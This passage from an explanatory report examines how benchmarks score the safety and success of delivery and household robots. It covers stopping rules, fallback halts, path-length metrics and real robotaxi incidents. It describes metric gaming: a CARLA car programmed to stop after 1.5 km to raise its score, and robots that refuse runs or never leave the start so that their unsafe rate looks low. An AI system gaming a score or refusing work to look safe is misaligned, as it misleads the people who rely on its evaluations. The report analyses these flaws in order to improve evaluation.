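- A: (62 + 18 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.788
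- B: (60 + 36 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.828

### A higher score for stopping early

A merged score can also encourage bad behaviour once developers optimise for it. The best-documented case comes from a public competition on CARLA, a driving simulator. The competition's driving score, like Bench2Drive's, multiplied route completion by a penalty for each infraction. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) showed that a car could score higher on long routes by stopping before the end.

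Suppose infractions multiply a car's score by a factor q, on average, for every kilometre it drives. If it completes a fraction x of a route L kilometres long, its expected score is roughly:

score = 100 · x · q^(xL)

Driving further increases x, the fraction of the route completed, but shrinks the penalty term exponentially. The score peaks at x = −1 / (L ln q), if that is less than 1, where L is the route length in kilometres and q is the penalty multiplier per kilometre. For Zimmerlin and colleagues' car, q was about 0.43 and L about 10.3 km, so the best fraction was 11.5%, or 1.2 km. They programmed the car to set its target speed to zero after 1.5 km. Its average route completion fell from 68.5% to 11.5%, and its driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10.

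The car was stopping on the road wherever it was after 1.5 km, and its driving had not improved. An unsafe-stop rate would have counted many of those stops as dangerous.

CARLA later changed the formula to discourage this strategy. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new penalty as:

penalty = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ · nⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is a coefficient for their severity. If infractions build up in proportion to distance, the score becomes 100x / (1 + kx) for some constant k, which always rises with x. Stopping early no longer pays on average, although each additional kilometre adds less than the one before.

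The rule for driving too slowly also affects the driving score. One system, Hydra-NeXt, scores 65.89 when slow driving reduces the score and 73.86 under a version of the test that reports speed separately and allows more time.

### A limit on danger

An evaluator can set a maximum unsafe rate and compare success only among the systems that stay within it, instead of converting danger into lost points. Research on safe reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error under safety constraints, has long used this approach. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) marks whether each method stays within a limit on safety violations and highlights the one with the highest reward among those that do.

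With a limit of 10%, only B qualifies, so it wins. With a limit of 25%, both qualify and A wins on success, 80 to 62. With a limit of 3%, neither qualifies. B wins under any limit from 4% up to, but not including, 20%, so the result depends on the choice of limit, just as it does on the choice of weight. The evaluator should set the limit or weight before testing, as with the margin around a hazard zone.

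People can understand and debate a limit on unsafe runs more easily than a value for w. An operator can say whether ten unsafe runs in 100 would be acceptable, but would probably struggle to say whether w should be 1 or 1.25, even though the winner depends on that choice.

A limit also has to suit the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied the same cost limit to six simulated tasks. In two of them, every method's reward fell to almost nothing, so the test could not distinguish between the methods. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, lets researchers adjust the limit to make its tasks easier or harder. That makes sense for comparing learning methods, but an operator shouldn't relax a reasonable limit for street robots just because every system fails it, since that failure means none of them is ready for the street.

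The main weakness of a limit is that it ignores how far a system is from it. If the limit is 10%, a system with an unsafe rate of 9.9% can win while one with 10.1% is disqualified, and improving from 9% to 1% does not raise a system's rank. Publishing the four outcome counts with the ranking would largely solve this, because readers could see how close each system was to the limit.

The four counts don't measure how serious each unsafe run was, so Fan and colleagues report a separate severity score between 0 and 1, based on the worst violation in each run. If the limit on contact force is 200 newtons, a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005, 300 scores 0.5, and 400 or more scores 1. Among the nine kitchen models, π0 had the highest average severity (0.318) but the fewest unsafe successes (12.3% of runs), so a limit on unsafe successes alone would have favoured it. For street robots, an evaluator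 could set separate limits for different hazards, perhaps allowing a wheel over the kerb in 5% of runs but no stops on a railway line.

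## Whether a stopped robot is a safe robot

A limit on unsafe runs is only useful if the evaluator classifies every run correctly, and runs in which the robot halts are easy to misclassify. Evaluators often assume that a halted robot has done no harm. Some researchers adopt this rule on purpose, but others may adopt it without noticing, because their simulator ends the run when the robot stops, before anything can hit it.

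### The case for halting

A stationary robot can't run anyone over. People can walk round it, and its operator has time to look through its camera and send someone to fetch it. Stopping also takes little understanding of the scene, so a lost robot can do it even if it can't tell which direction is safe.

A robot that moves at the wrong moment can cause injuries. On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. Up to nine people suffered injuries. Starship, which operated the robot, said the robot had misread the signal because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the lights. A robot that waits at the kerb when its reading of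 a signal is uncertain would avoid some accidents like this, but only if its software detects the uncertainty.

Small robots can also halt almost at once. With speed v, reaction time ρ and braking rate b, the stopping distance is:

d = vρ + v² / (2b)

With a reaction time of 0.3 s and a braking rate of 5 m/s², a robot moving at 1.5 m/s stops in about 0.7 m, while a car moving at 18 m/s (65 km/h) needs about 38 m.

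Even for cars, braking hard usually prevents a collision. In *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023) used the same reaction time and braking rate to simulate a car turning across oncoming traffic. The car braked as hard as it could from 2,916 combinations of starting positions and speeds, each tested with eight different behaviours of the oncoming car. In 2,358 combinations (81%), no collision occurred in any of the eight simulations. In some of the other 558, the car could not have avoided a collision whatever it did, but Haydon and colleagues note that speeding up to clear the junction may be safe in cases where braking is not.

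The simulation ends once one car has cleared the shared area or both cars have stopped. It therefore tests whether a car can stop without crashing, but not what happens to a car that stays in the junction.

### The minimal risk condition

Self-driving cars are formally required to bring themselves to a "minimal risk condition" when they can't continue safely. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued."

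Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons why a car might need to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, including a power failure, a lost radio link, sudden ice and a passenger who interferes with the controls. The car typically slows down, pulls over, stops and switches on its hazard lights. Under EU rules, it may leave that position only after a self-check or a human operator has confirmed that the cause has gone. If the cause can't be removed, the rules offer almost no guidance on what to do with the car.

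The word "minimal" means the lowest risk available at that moment, which may still be high. If a car's motor dies on a level crossing, staying there may be its only option. The Californian definition also covers only the risk of a crash, so a car can satisfy it while blocking an ambulance.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that stopping a car without analysing its surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. Many stops by language-model robots would not meet that standard, because the system doesn't choose where to stop when the robot reaches its step limit or stands still waiting for the model's output.

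### A traffic lane, a hard shoulder or off the road

Kröger and Brettin rank stopping places by risk, but they base the order on judgement rather than measurements and warn that real data could change it. They consider a motorway traffic lane the most dangerous place to stop, because the surrounding traffic is so fast. Stopping in a lane in town is less dangerous, since traffic is slower and drivers are more used to stationary vehicles. The hard shoulder is usually the least risky. If even that is too dangerous, the operator may have the car limp to the next exit or parking area.

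Moving a stopped car is also risky. The operator's connection could fail halfway, leaving the car somewhere worse, or a damaged car could swerve into a faster lane. Other drivers may have adjusted to the stationary car and be surprised when it sets off. The operator may therefore face an unacceptable risk whether they move the car or leave it where it is. Kröger and Brettin suggest avoiding this choice by keeping automated cars off roads where a fallback stop would be too dangerous, even if the car can normally drive there.

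The same trade-off applies to a pavement robot that develops a fault halfway across a road. If the far kerb is 5 m away and the robot moves at 1.5 m/s, it can get there in just over three seconds. If it halts and someone takes 15 minutes to collect it, it spends about 270 times as long in the road. A blanket rule to halt at any sign of trouble ignores the type of fault. Continuing is clearly better if the model is slow to answer and the way is clear, but much less attractive if the camera has failed, because the robot could then drive into somebody.

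### Stops that got in the way

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of self-driving vehicles causing trouble on the street. In one, a robotaxi stalled in the roadway after a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way to the scene. First responders had to steer the robotaxi away by hand. Three people died in the shooting and 14 went to hospital, but the paper does not link any death to the delay.

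Also in Austin, several robotaxis pulled over and stopped as a safety measure during severe weather. They did what the minimal risk condition requires, but some partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

The survey's main table lists 11 entries, which Tandon and colleagues describe as a small sample. Seven concern vehicles that stopped in the way. The other four concern moving vehicles, including one that drove away from police officers and one that dragged a pedestrian. The survey is good evidence that harmful stops occur, but it can't show how common they are or how many crashes the same cautious stopping prevented.

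Other reports suggest that these were not isolated cases. In July 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, described a "clear pattern" of autonomous vehicles interfering with first responders, including by blocking ambulances and firefighters and driving into emergency scenes.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 stalled about 1,500 Waymo robotaxis, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, published by Senator Dave Cortese's office. Emergency crews who tried to reach the companies reportedly waited up to 53 minutes. Cortese was promoting a bill on the subject, so his office had a reason to choose striking figures.

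Delivery robots have caused similar trouble on a smaller scale. Tandon and colleagues include one that blocked a fire engine at a junction in Hollywood in 2025. The clearest case is the robot that a train destroyed in Miami in January 2026, because it stood still throughout. FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026) reports that a witness told the video agency Storyful that a delivery worker had called the company to report the robot's location, and that the train arrived within minutes. A halt is supposed to give people time to raise the alarm, and someone did, but help didn't come in time. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026), Coco later said that the robot was not making a delivery at the time, so a success rate calculated only from deliveries would leave the incident out.

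A case in San Diego ended better because the vehicle moved. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* describes a car that became stranded on the tracks with the crossing gates down on 17 November 2026. The car reversed through a gate arm, damaging it, and no train hit the car. A score that penalizes contact but treats standing still as safe would have rated the car higher if it had stayed on the tracks.

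None of these accounts mentions a language model, and Coco blamed the Miami failure on hardware, so they can't be used to estimate how often language-model robots will stop in dangerous places. But once a robot has stopped on a railway line, the danger depends on the location and how long the robot stays there, whatever software it runs.

The San Francisco outage also points to a risk that tests of single robots can't reveal. If a fleet gets its decisions from one remote model, an outage could halt every robot at once. A company with enough staff to retrieve three robots an hour would need 100 hours to retrieve 300.

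### Scoring a fallback halt by its place

An evaluator should therefore check a fallback halt against the hazard map the same way as a chosen STOP. California already does something similar for cars. Under rules adopted in April 2026, companies must report "vehicle immobilizations", according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in an active travel lane and can't continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely.

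This definition depends on where a car stops, but not on how long it stays there. A car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes and then drives on by itself after advice from a remote assistant apparently doesn't count, while one that needs a remote driver after 30 seconds does. An earlier draft bill, reproduced by LegiPlex, defined immobilization by time, with a threshold of at most 180 seconds, and excluded stops to pick up or drop off passengers or goods.

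Ordinary tests may produce too few fallback halts to show where a robot tends to stop. An evaluator can create more by cutting the connection to the model at a random moment in each run. If a tenth of a route's nodes are inside junctions, a robot that spends equal time at each node and freezes when the connection fails will stop in a junction 10% of the time. A simple on-board program that finishes crossing the junction before halting should stop there much less often, and the difference between its rate and 10% would measure how much the fallback helps.

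The test should also cut the connection when continuing would be dangerous, for instance when a pedestrian has just stepped in front of the robot. Otherwise, a fallback that always drives on to the next kerb could get an excellent score.

### Time until removal

A stop can become more dangerous the longer it lasts. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), which draws on interviews with experts, gives the example of a car that stays behind another vehicle. Waiting carries little risk at first, but a long wait may make the situation less safe as the traffic changes.

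Kröger and Brettin cite an earlier proposal to judge fallback stops by how often they happen, how risky the positions are, and how quickly someone resolves them. These three quantities fit together in one formula:

expected incidents = Σ λᵢ · Tᵢ

The sum runs over all stops, so more frequent stops add more terms. λᵢ is the average number of incidents per minute for a robot standing at the location of stop i, and Tᵢ is the number of minutes until the robot leaves or someone removes it. Like the earlier estimate for the Miami tracks, the formula assumes a constant rate of danger.

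Suppose two companies each make 1,000 deliveries in the same district:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Robots that halted on the way | 20 | 8 |
| Halts in a traffic lane | 5 | 4 |
| Average time until removal from the lane | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total time in traffic lanes | 30 minutes | 120 minutes |

Company A's robots halt more often and make more unsafe stops than Company B's, but they spend only a quarter as long in traffic. If every lane is equally dangerous, Company A should expect a quarter as many incidents, even though Company B would look safer on unsafe-stop rate alone.

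Part of this difference comes from the companies' staff rather than their robots, so removal times are weak evidence of which navigation model is better. An evaluator comparing models should assume the same removal time for every robot, while an operator estimating the danger on a particular street should use its own removal time.

Good figures for removal times are scarce, but Californian law may lead to better ones for cars. Conklin (2026), who lobbied for Senator Cortese's bill on behalf of the state's cities, writes in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that companies had no duty to send help to the scene under the law at the time. The bill requires such help and more reporting of response times. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports that the new penalties apply after 30 minutes.

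That may work as a threshold for a fine, but it would be a poor one for a safety score. One of the cases Senator Dave Cortese's office cited in support of the bill involved a car stranded near a grass fire, which a highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to move. Even that case might not have led to a penalty. The Miami robot had been on the tracks for about half that time.

### The robot that never leaves the start

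A robot that stays in its depot has an unsafe-stop rate of zero. A developer can exploit this without building a robot that never moves, because refusing some of the runs is enough. If a robot ends a share u of its runs unsafely, and it refuses a share p of all runs at random, its new rate is:

unsafe-stop rate = (1 − p) · u

A robot that is unsafe on 12% of its runs could meet a 3% limit by refusing three-quarters of them at random, but each run it did attempt would be as dangerous as before.

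There are three common ways to score inaction, and they can put the same robots in opposite orders. Suppose an evaluator tests three robots on the same 100 routes, and every robot that ends in a hazard zone has also missed its goal:

| How the run ended | Idle robot | Cautious robot | Bold robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal safely | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Never left the start | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Halted on the way, in a safe place | 0 | 22 | 6 |
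| Halted on the way, in a hazard zone | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Issued STOP in a hazard zone | 0 | 2 | 10 |

If the evaluator counts every halt as safe, the unsafe rates are 0% for the idle robot, 2% for the cautious one and 10% for the bold one, so the bold robot looks five times as dangerous as the cautious one. Scoring halts by where they happen raises the cautious robot's rate to 8% and the bold robot's to 14%, which is less than twice as high. Three-quarters of the cautious robot's unsafe endings are fallback halts that were counted as safe under the first method. The idle robot still has the lowest rate because its depot is a safe place.

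If the evaluator treats inaction as a failure, the scores are 0%, 60% and 80%, and the order reverses. The idle robot no longer ranks first, but a robot that waits safely at a kerb and calls for help gets the same zero as one that halts on a railway line. This scoring could also encourage developers to make robots guess when they should ask, since a wrong guess scores no lower than a halt, and some guesses will be right. SafeEmbodAI instead gives partial credit for a timeout.

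Recording inaction as a separate outcome avoids both problems. Readers can see from the table that the idle robot is useless, that the cautious one often needs help, and that the bold one makes more bad decisions about where to stop. The evaluator can still report an unsafe-stop rate for all runs, as long as it appears beside the share of runs in which the robot never left. This is the best of the three rules, although a single number would be more convenient.

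The category should also separate the reasons for inaction. A refusal because of danger differs from a software crash or a failure to produce a usable program, which happened in many runs of the household obstacle benchmark. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang and colleagues count a refusal as safe only if the model gives the danger as its reason.

A robot's stated reason for refusing can still be wrong, so the evaluator needs to know which refusals were sensible. One method is to mark before the test whether each route has a safe way through. Refusing to cross a flooded underpass is then correct if there is no other way, while refusing to walk along a clear pavement is a failure.

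The unsafe-stop rate among attempted runs can also help show whether a robot refuses routes because they are dangerous. Suppose 20 of 100 routes are unusually dangerous, and a robot that attempts them all stops unsafely on eight of those 20 and four of the other 80, a rate of 12%. The rate among attempted runs falls to 5% if the robot refuses only the 20 dangerous routes, but stays at about 12% if it refuses 20 at random. A fall therefore suggests that the robot can recognise danger, provided the test has enough runs to rule out luck.

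Finally, the evaluator has to decide what counts as leaving the start. If any movement is enough, a robot that rolls 1 m out of its depot and halts counts as a safe attempt. Requiring more distance doesn't solve the problem, because a robot can still halt just past the new threshold. It is better to record how much of the route each robot covered before it halted, so that readers can distinguish a robot that stopped near the start from one that stopped near its destination.

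## Whether safer behaviour costs success and path length

Safer behaviour sometimes reduces the number of deliveries a robot completes, but in some tests robots became both safer and more successful. The standard measures give lower scores to robots that halt often or take long detours, and part of the apparent trade-off comes from how researchers calculate those scores.

### A detour of 100 metres

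SPL multiplies each success by the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, so it penalises even sensible detours. Suppose the shortest route to a goal is 300 m long and runs through a hazard zone, such as a busy road with no pavement, and the shortest route that avoids the zone is 400 m. A robot that reaches the goal by the safer route scores 300/400 = 0.75, while one that takes the road scores 1.

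An evaluator can correct for this by using the shortest safe route as the reference path, which gives the careful robot 400/400 = 1.

Even with the new reference, the robot still travels an extra 100 m, which delays the delivery by about 67 seconds at 1.5 m/s. Publishing the distance travelled next to SPL would show this extra distance. Wang and colleagues already list average distance among the standard metrics, under the name trajectory length.

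A safe reference also leaves the careless robot with a perfect score, because SPL can't exceed 1. One possible fix comes from *VLN-NF* (2026), a test in which some instructions ask for an object that doesn't exist. To discourage robots from giving up early, its main score multiplies SPL by a factor that penalises paths shorter than the reference:

factor = min(1, p/ℓ)

Here p is the distance the robot travelled and ℓ is the length of the reference path.

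| | SPL, shortest route as reference | SPL, safe route as reference | Safe reference with the extra factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m by the safe route | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 300 m through the hazard zone | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 400 m, wandering through the hazard zone | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

As the last row shows, an evaluator can't tell from path length alone whether a robot entered the zone, so the factor doesn't replace a separate danger metric.

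### Limits of a safe reference path

The reliability of a safe reference route depends on the hazard map used to calculate it. If the evaluator widens the margin around a road by half a metre, a narrow pavement may become unusable and the safe route may grow from 400 m to 600 m. The SPL of a robot that travelled 600 m would then rise from 0.67 to 1 without any change in its behaviour.

The path-length calculation adds some error. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), which tests models on 180 tasks in the video game Minecraft, uses A* search to find the shortest path through every place the robot has to visit. That path's length depends on the grid spacing and on a simplified model of how the player moves. The benchmark also records the player's position only about once a second, so it can miss some of the distance travelled.

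A reference path can also rely on information the robot didn't have. *Dynamical Audio-Visual Navigation* (2022), in which robots chase a moving sound, uses the shortest distance to a place where the robot could have caught the source. The paper acknowledges that a robot may be unable to match this without knowing in advance where the source will go. Roadworks create the same problem for street robots. Suppose a path is closed and no sign at the start says so. A robot that goes 100 m towards the closure, finds the barrier, returns and then takes the 400 m safe route has travelled 600 m, so its SPL is 0.67 even though it did nothing wrong.

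Some goals have no safe route. The evaluator then has to choose the least dangerous route as the reference, which means deciding how many metres of detour to accept to avoid one metre of travel in the road.

SPL also penalises some kinds of caution but not others. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that the metric rewards tight turns around obstacles and doesn't penalise pauses. A robot therefore lowers its score slightly by giving a pushchair a wide berth, but not by waiting two minutes for a green signal.

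### Halting at the kerb

Caution can also prevent a robot from arriving. Suppose that in each of 100 runs a robot reaches the kerb of a junction 30 m before its goal, and that it has some measure of its own confidence. If it always went on, the runs would end like this:

| Confidence at the kerb | Runs | Reach the goal | Stop in the junction | Stop in a safe but wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
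| High | 50 | 48 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 30 | 21 | 4 | 5 |
| Low | 20 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

The operator can instead make the robot halt at the kerb whenever its confidence is too low. Assume that stops in the junction are 20 m from the goal and stops in other wrong places are 40 m away. Each choice of threshold then gives a different set of scores:

| The robot halts at the kerb | TC | Unsafe-stop rate | Mean SPD |
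|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 74% | 13% | 7.8 m |
| When confidence is low | 69% | 5% | 9.4 m |
| When confidence is low or medium | 48% | 1% | 15.6 m |
| Always | 0% | 0% | 30 m |

Both arrival scores, TC and SPD, get worse from each row of the table to the next, while the danger falls. A reader who saw only these scores would conclude that the robot had become worse at navigating.

Plotting the unsafe-stop rate against TC for every threshold gives a danger-success curve, whose slope shows how much TC falls as unsafe stops are reduced. Halting when confidence is low prevents eight unsafe stops but loses five completed runs. Extending the rule to medium confidence prevents four more unsafe stops but loses another 21 completed runs. Halting every time prevents the last unsafe stop but loses 48 more runs.

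The curve also shows whether the robot's confidence predicts its failures. A robot that halted in a random 20% of runs would have a TC of about 59% and an unsafe-stop rate of about 10%, compared with 69% and 5% for the one that halts when its confidence is low. Random halting produces a straight line between the first and last rows of the table. The further a robot's curve lies from that line, towards higher TC and fewer unsafe stops, the better its confidence predicts failure.

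Most papers report results for a single setting, which gives only one point on the curve of task completion (TC) against unsafe stops. If one system has a TC of 69% with 5% unsafe stops and another has 60% with 2%, the second may be the better system or the same system with a stricter threshold. Testing both at several thresholds would show which is better, unless their curves cross. In that case, the better choice depends on how many unsafe stops the operator will accept.

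### When contact itself costs success

The tests by Pham and colleagues include a case in which safety and success rose together. They found contact in many successful runs. In the typical successful run with contact, the first contact came well before arrival, between 32% and 46% of the way through, depending on the system.

The simulator made collisions look harmless by letting robots slide along walls. When sliding was disabled, 44% to 91% of the successful runs that had included contact became failures, compared with 11% to 42% of the contact-free ones.

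Pham and colleagues then added a guard that checks every forward move before the robot makes it. The guard needs no training and works in four steps:

1. It blocks the move if the robot has already tried to go forward from the same position and heading and moved less than 1 cm.
2. It also blocks the move if the depth cameras show that it would leave less than 5 cm between the robot and an obstacle.
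3. After blocking a move, it looks for the smallest turn, up to 90 degrees either way, that opens a clear path. The robot turns and makes one forward move, which the guard checks as well.
4. It hands control back to the navigation system, which plans again from the new position.

If the depth check blocks three moves in a row, the guard starts letting such moves through, so that false alarms can't trap the robot.

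With sliding off, the guard cut the number of collision steps (moves that an obstacle cut short) by 62% to 98% across five systems, and raised success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. With sliding on, it removed 58% to 88% of collision steps in the four systems tested, and success rates hardly changed (−0.8 to +0.7 points). Two of the systems show the pattern:

| | Success rate, without and with guard | Success without contact | Collision steps per run |
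|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1, sliding off | 50.5% → 57.4% | 29.1% → 39.2% | 18.1 → 3.2 |
| StreamVLN, sliding off | 27.7% → 50.1% | 22.8% → 29.7% | 201.5 → 6.8 |
| ETP-R1, sliding on | 64.6% → 63.8% | 37.7% → 50.1% | 3.9 → 1.4 |
| StreamVLN, sliding on | 56.0% → 56.7% | 34.4% → 42.5% | 26.0 → 9.4 |

Success rose because robots got stuck less often. StreamVLN ran out of steps in 52.9% of runs without the guard, often while pushing against the same obstacle, and in 1.1% with it.

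Testing the two checks separately on ETP-R1 shows where the gains in success and safety came from. The memory of failed moves alone raised success to 57.6%, as high as with the full guard, but contact-free success stayed at 29.1%. The depth check alone raised contact-free success to 39.2%, but overall success only to 52.9%. Most of the extra arrivals came from freeing stuck robots, while the depth check's looking ahead helped more robots arrive without contact.

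Raising the clearance that triggers the depth check makes the robot more cautious, so varying it traces a danger-success curve. As the clearance increased from 2 cm to 20 cm, ETP-R1's contact-free success rate rose from 33.6% to about 47%, levelling off from 10 cm upwards. Its overall success rate stayed between 57.2% and 59.1%, so the extra caution had little effect on task completion.

When the guard also stored obstacles from the last eight depth images, contact-free success rose from 39.2% to 44.1%, but overall success fell from 57.4% to 55.2%, probably because outdated points caused false alarms. A guard with perfect access to the simulator's map did much better on both measures, with 62.6% overall success and 61.3% contact-free success. Most of the remaining conflict between safety and success therefore seems to come from imperfect perception.

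The guard might still have made routes longer. *EffiNav* (2026) separates the two kinds of cost by dividing SPL by the success rate, which gives the average path efficiency of successful runs alone:

path efficiency = SPL / SR

For ETP-R1 with sliding off, this figure is 0.86 without the guard and 0.87 with it. For OmniNav, it falls from 0.96 to 0.93 with the guard, although the success rate almost doubles, from 31.4% to 60.7%. Some of that fall may come from the rescued runs, since a robot that has escaped from a corner will rarely have taken the shortest path.

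These results apply only in part to street robots. The guard has worked only in simulation, with no moving people, and the contact it prevents is with walls and furniture. It also broke long pushes into short touches, so separate collision events rose in three of the five systems even though collision steps fell. If the navigation system has already planned a STOP when the guard blocks a move, the guard carries out that STOP without checking where the robot is. The guard could therefore make a robot much better at avoiding walls without changing its unsafe-stop rate.

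### Shorter routes through three cities

The best evidence on how much distance safer behaviour adds comes from *SuReNav* (Koh, Jung and colleagues, 2026), which compared five route planners in 300 simulated environments based on maps of Milan, Baltimore and Capitol Hill. Each planner worked from a partly outdated map, because the researchers had changed up to three places along the way. Pavements were unrestricted. Roads, crossings, car parks and grass were undesirable but allowed, while buildings and water were forbidden.

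The planners don't follow written instructions, so the test concerns route choice rather than language understanding. SuReNav used 1,240 routes that people had drawn on maps to learn which undesirable areas to accept. To measure danger, Koh and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to rate the risk of each type of surface, averaged the ratings, and added up the risk along the path.

D\* Lite, a long-established planner that uses fixed weights to search for the path with the lowest total, had the highest SPL, but it often cut across roads and lawns and had about twice SuReNav's total risk. COA\*, which is designed to enter as few undesirable areas as possible, had slightly lower risk than SuReNav in some tests in Milan and Capitol Hill, but its paths were about 50% longer. ViPlanner, which works from camera images, reached 51% of its goals, and all the other planners reached every goal.

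Success was 100% for the other four, so their differences in SPL come entirely from path length. Part of the difference is a real loss of efficiency, since COA\*'s routes were longer, but part probably comes from the scoring. The reference is the shortest feasible path, and a run fails only if the robot enters a building or water, so the reference can apparently cut across a road. A planner that goes round by a crossing therefore scores lower, like the careful robot with its 400 m route.

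The risk score has the opposite fault, because it grows with distance even on safe ground. Suppose pavement has a risk of 0.1 per metre and road has 0.8. A 300 m route with 50 m in the road totals 250 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.8 = 65. A 700 m route entirely on pavement totals 70, so it would count as more dangerous. The ratings also come from language models, not accident figures, so "twice the risk" doesn't mean twice as many accidents.

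Longer paths aren't necessarily safer. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* tested eight models under two control methods, in which the model either wrote a program that set the clearance for a route planner or picked points on an image of the room. All eight models travelled further when they picked points, yet 10.5% to 22.2% of their successes included a collision, compared with 0.5% to 5.1% when they wrote programs. The extra distance may have come from the same poor planning as the collisions.

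### Safety instructions that slow the robot down

The simplest way to make a language-model robot more careful is to instruct it to be. The household benchmark tested this on 625 tasks in simulated kitchens, with obstacles including a crawling baby, a vase and a cardboard box. The three added instructions were to set clearance and speed for each obstacle separately, to consider how likely and how harmful a collision would be, and to do both.

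The benchmark measures appropriate caution with an index from −1 to 1. It rises when a robot gives living beings more room and moves more gently around them than around fragile objects, and treats fragile objects with more care than sturdy ones. The same instructions had very different effects on two sizes of the model Qwen3.5:

| | Larger model (9B): success | Caution index | Smaller model (4B): success | Caution index |
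|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 99.5% | 0.38 | 96.8% | 0.33 |
| Each obstacle separately | 99.7% | 0.47 | 73.1% | 0.59 |
| Collision risk | 99.5% | 0.39 | 47.7% | 0.44 |
| Both | 98.7% | 0.51 | 73.8% | 0.53 |

The larger model became somewhat more careful with almost no loss of performance. The smaller model's success rate fell by between 23 and 49 percentage points. It avoided nearly all contact in the runs it completed, but only 3.8% of all its runs had originally been successes with a collision. Its caution scores are also less certain, because they cover only the 217 tasks that it completed without a collision under every version tested.

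The benchmark paper attributes the loss to speed. The smaller model commanded much slower movement, and the robot ran out of time. The loss would then be partly due to the time limit, which the researchers chose.

The larger model's result is less encouraging than it looks, for a related reason. The speeds it requested did not take effect in any of its runs, because it told the robot to slow down inside a small area around the obstacle and also to keep a clearance that kept it out of that area. The instructions had little effect on success and path length partly because the robot kept the clearance but never slowed down.

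When the researchers corrected this by having the model choose the clearance first and the slow area afterwards, the caution index rose to 0.58 and success fell to 96.5%. All 22 failures involved people or animals and a requested speed of 20% of normal or less. Doubling the time allowed for each stage of the path rescued only six of them. On average, the failed robots ended with their centre 55 cm from the person or animal, so these stalls should hardly count as successes for caution.

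With the combined instruction, the larger model's success fell by 0.8 points in a modern-style kitchen and by 6.7 points in an industrial-style one that had the same layout and obstacles but different colours. Estimates of how much safer behaviour reduces success can therefore depend on details unrelated to safety.

For models that turn camera images directly into movements, safety instructions often reduced task completion without making the successful runs safer. One version of the model π0.5 completed 47.7% of tasks when told only where to go. It completed 14.2% when also told to avoid the named obstacle, slow to half speed and keep a wider distance. The share of its successes that were free of collisions also fell, from 43% to 39%.

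A different method helped a related version of π0.5. Every five seconds, the researchers simulated four possible continuations and had a second model choose one. Success rose slightly, from 71.0% to 73.0%, and collision-free success rose from 37.9% to 44.6%. On a real robot, the method would need a good prediction of each continuation, because the robot can't try all four before choosing one.

### Thinking about hazards first

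In *IS-Bench*, Lu, Chen and colleagues tested whether models do better if they reason about danger before they act. Their 161 scenarios involve household tasks, such as putting food on a plate that turns out to be dirty, rather than navigation. The simulator checks each of 388 safety conditions when it matters, for example that the plate is clean before the food goes on it.

The paper tested 16 models, all now old, with three kinds of instruction: a general reminder to consider hazards, a request to list the hazards and plan around them, and the actual safety conditions the models had to meet. It reports that, compared with the general reminder, listing hazards first raised the share of safety conditions met by an average of 9.3 percentage points and lowered task success by 9.4. The published results for the 16 models suggest a larger drop in task success, averaging about 12 points.

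For GPT-4o, the fall was from 81.3% to 53.8%. Dividing its runs by outcome makes that look rather different:

| GPT-4o | General reminder | Lists hazards first | Receives the safety conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 33.8% | 33.8% | 67.5% |
| Completed unsafely | 47.5% | 20.0% | 8.8% |
| Not completed | 18.7% | 46.2% | 23.7% |

Safe successes stayed the same, so the net drop in successes was entirely in unsafe ones. That drop matters little to someone who doesn't want food on a dirty plate. But the model didn't turn those runs into safe successes, and it may still have created hazards in the tasks it failed to finish.

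The extra reasoning affected other models differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 3.8 points of success and gained 10 points of safe success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 20 points of success and 5 points of safe success.

The models could usually work safely when they received the actual safety conditions. Average success was then about 4 points lower than with the general reminder, instead of 12, and five of the 16 models completed more tasks than before.

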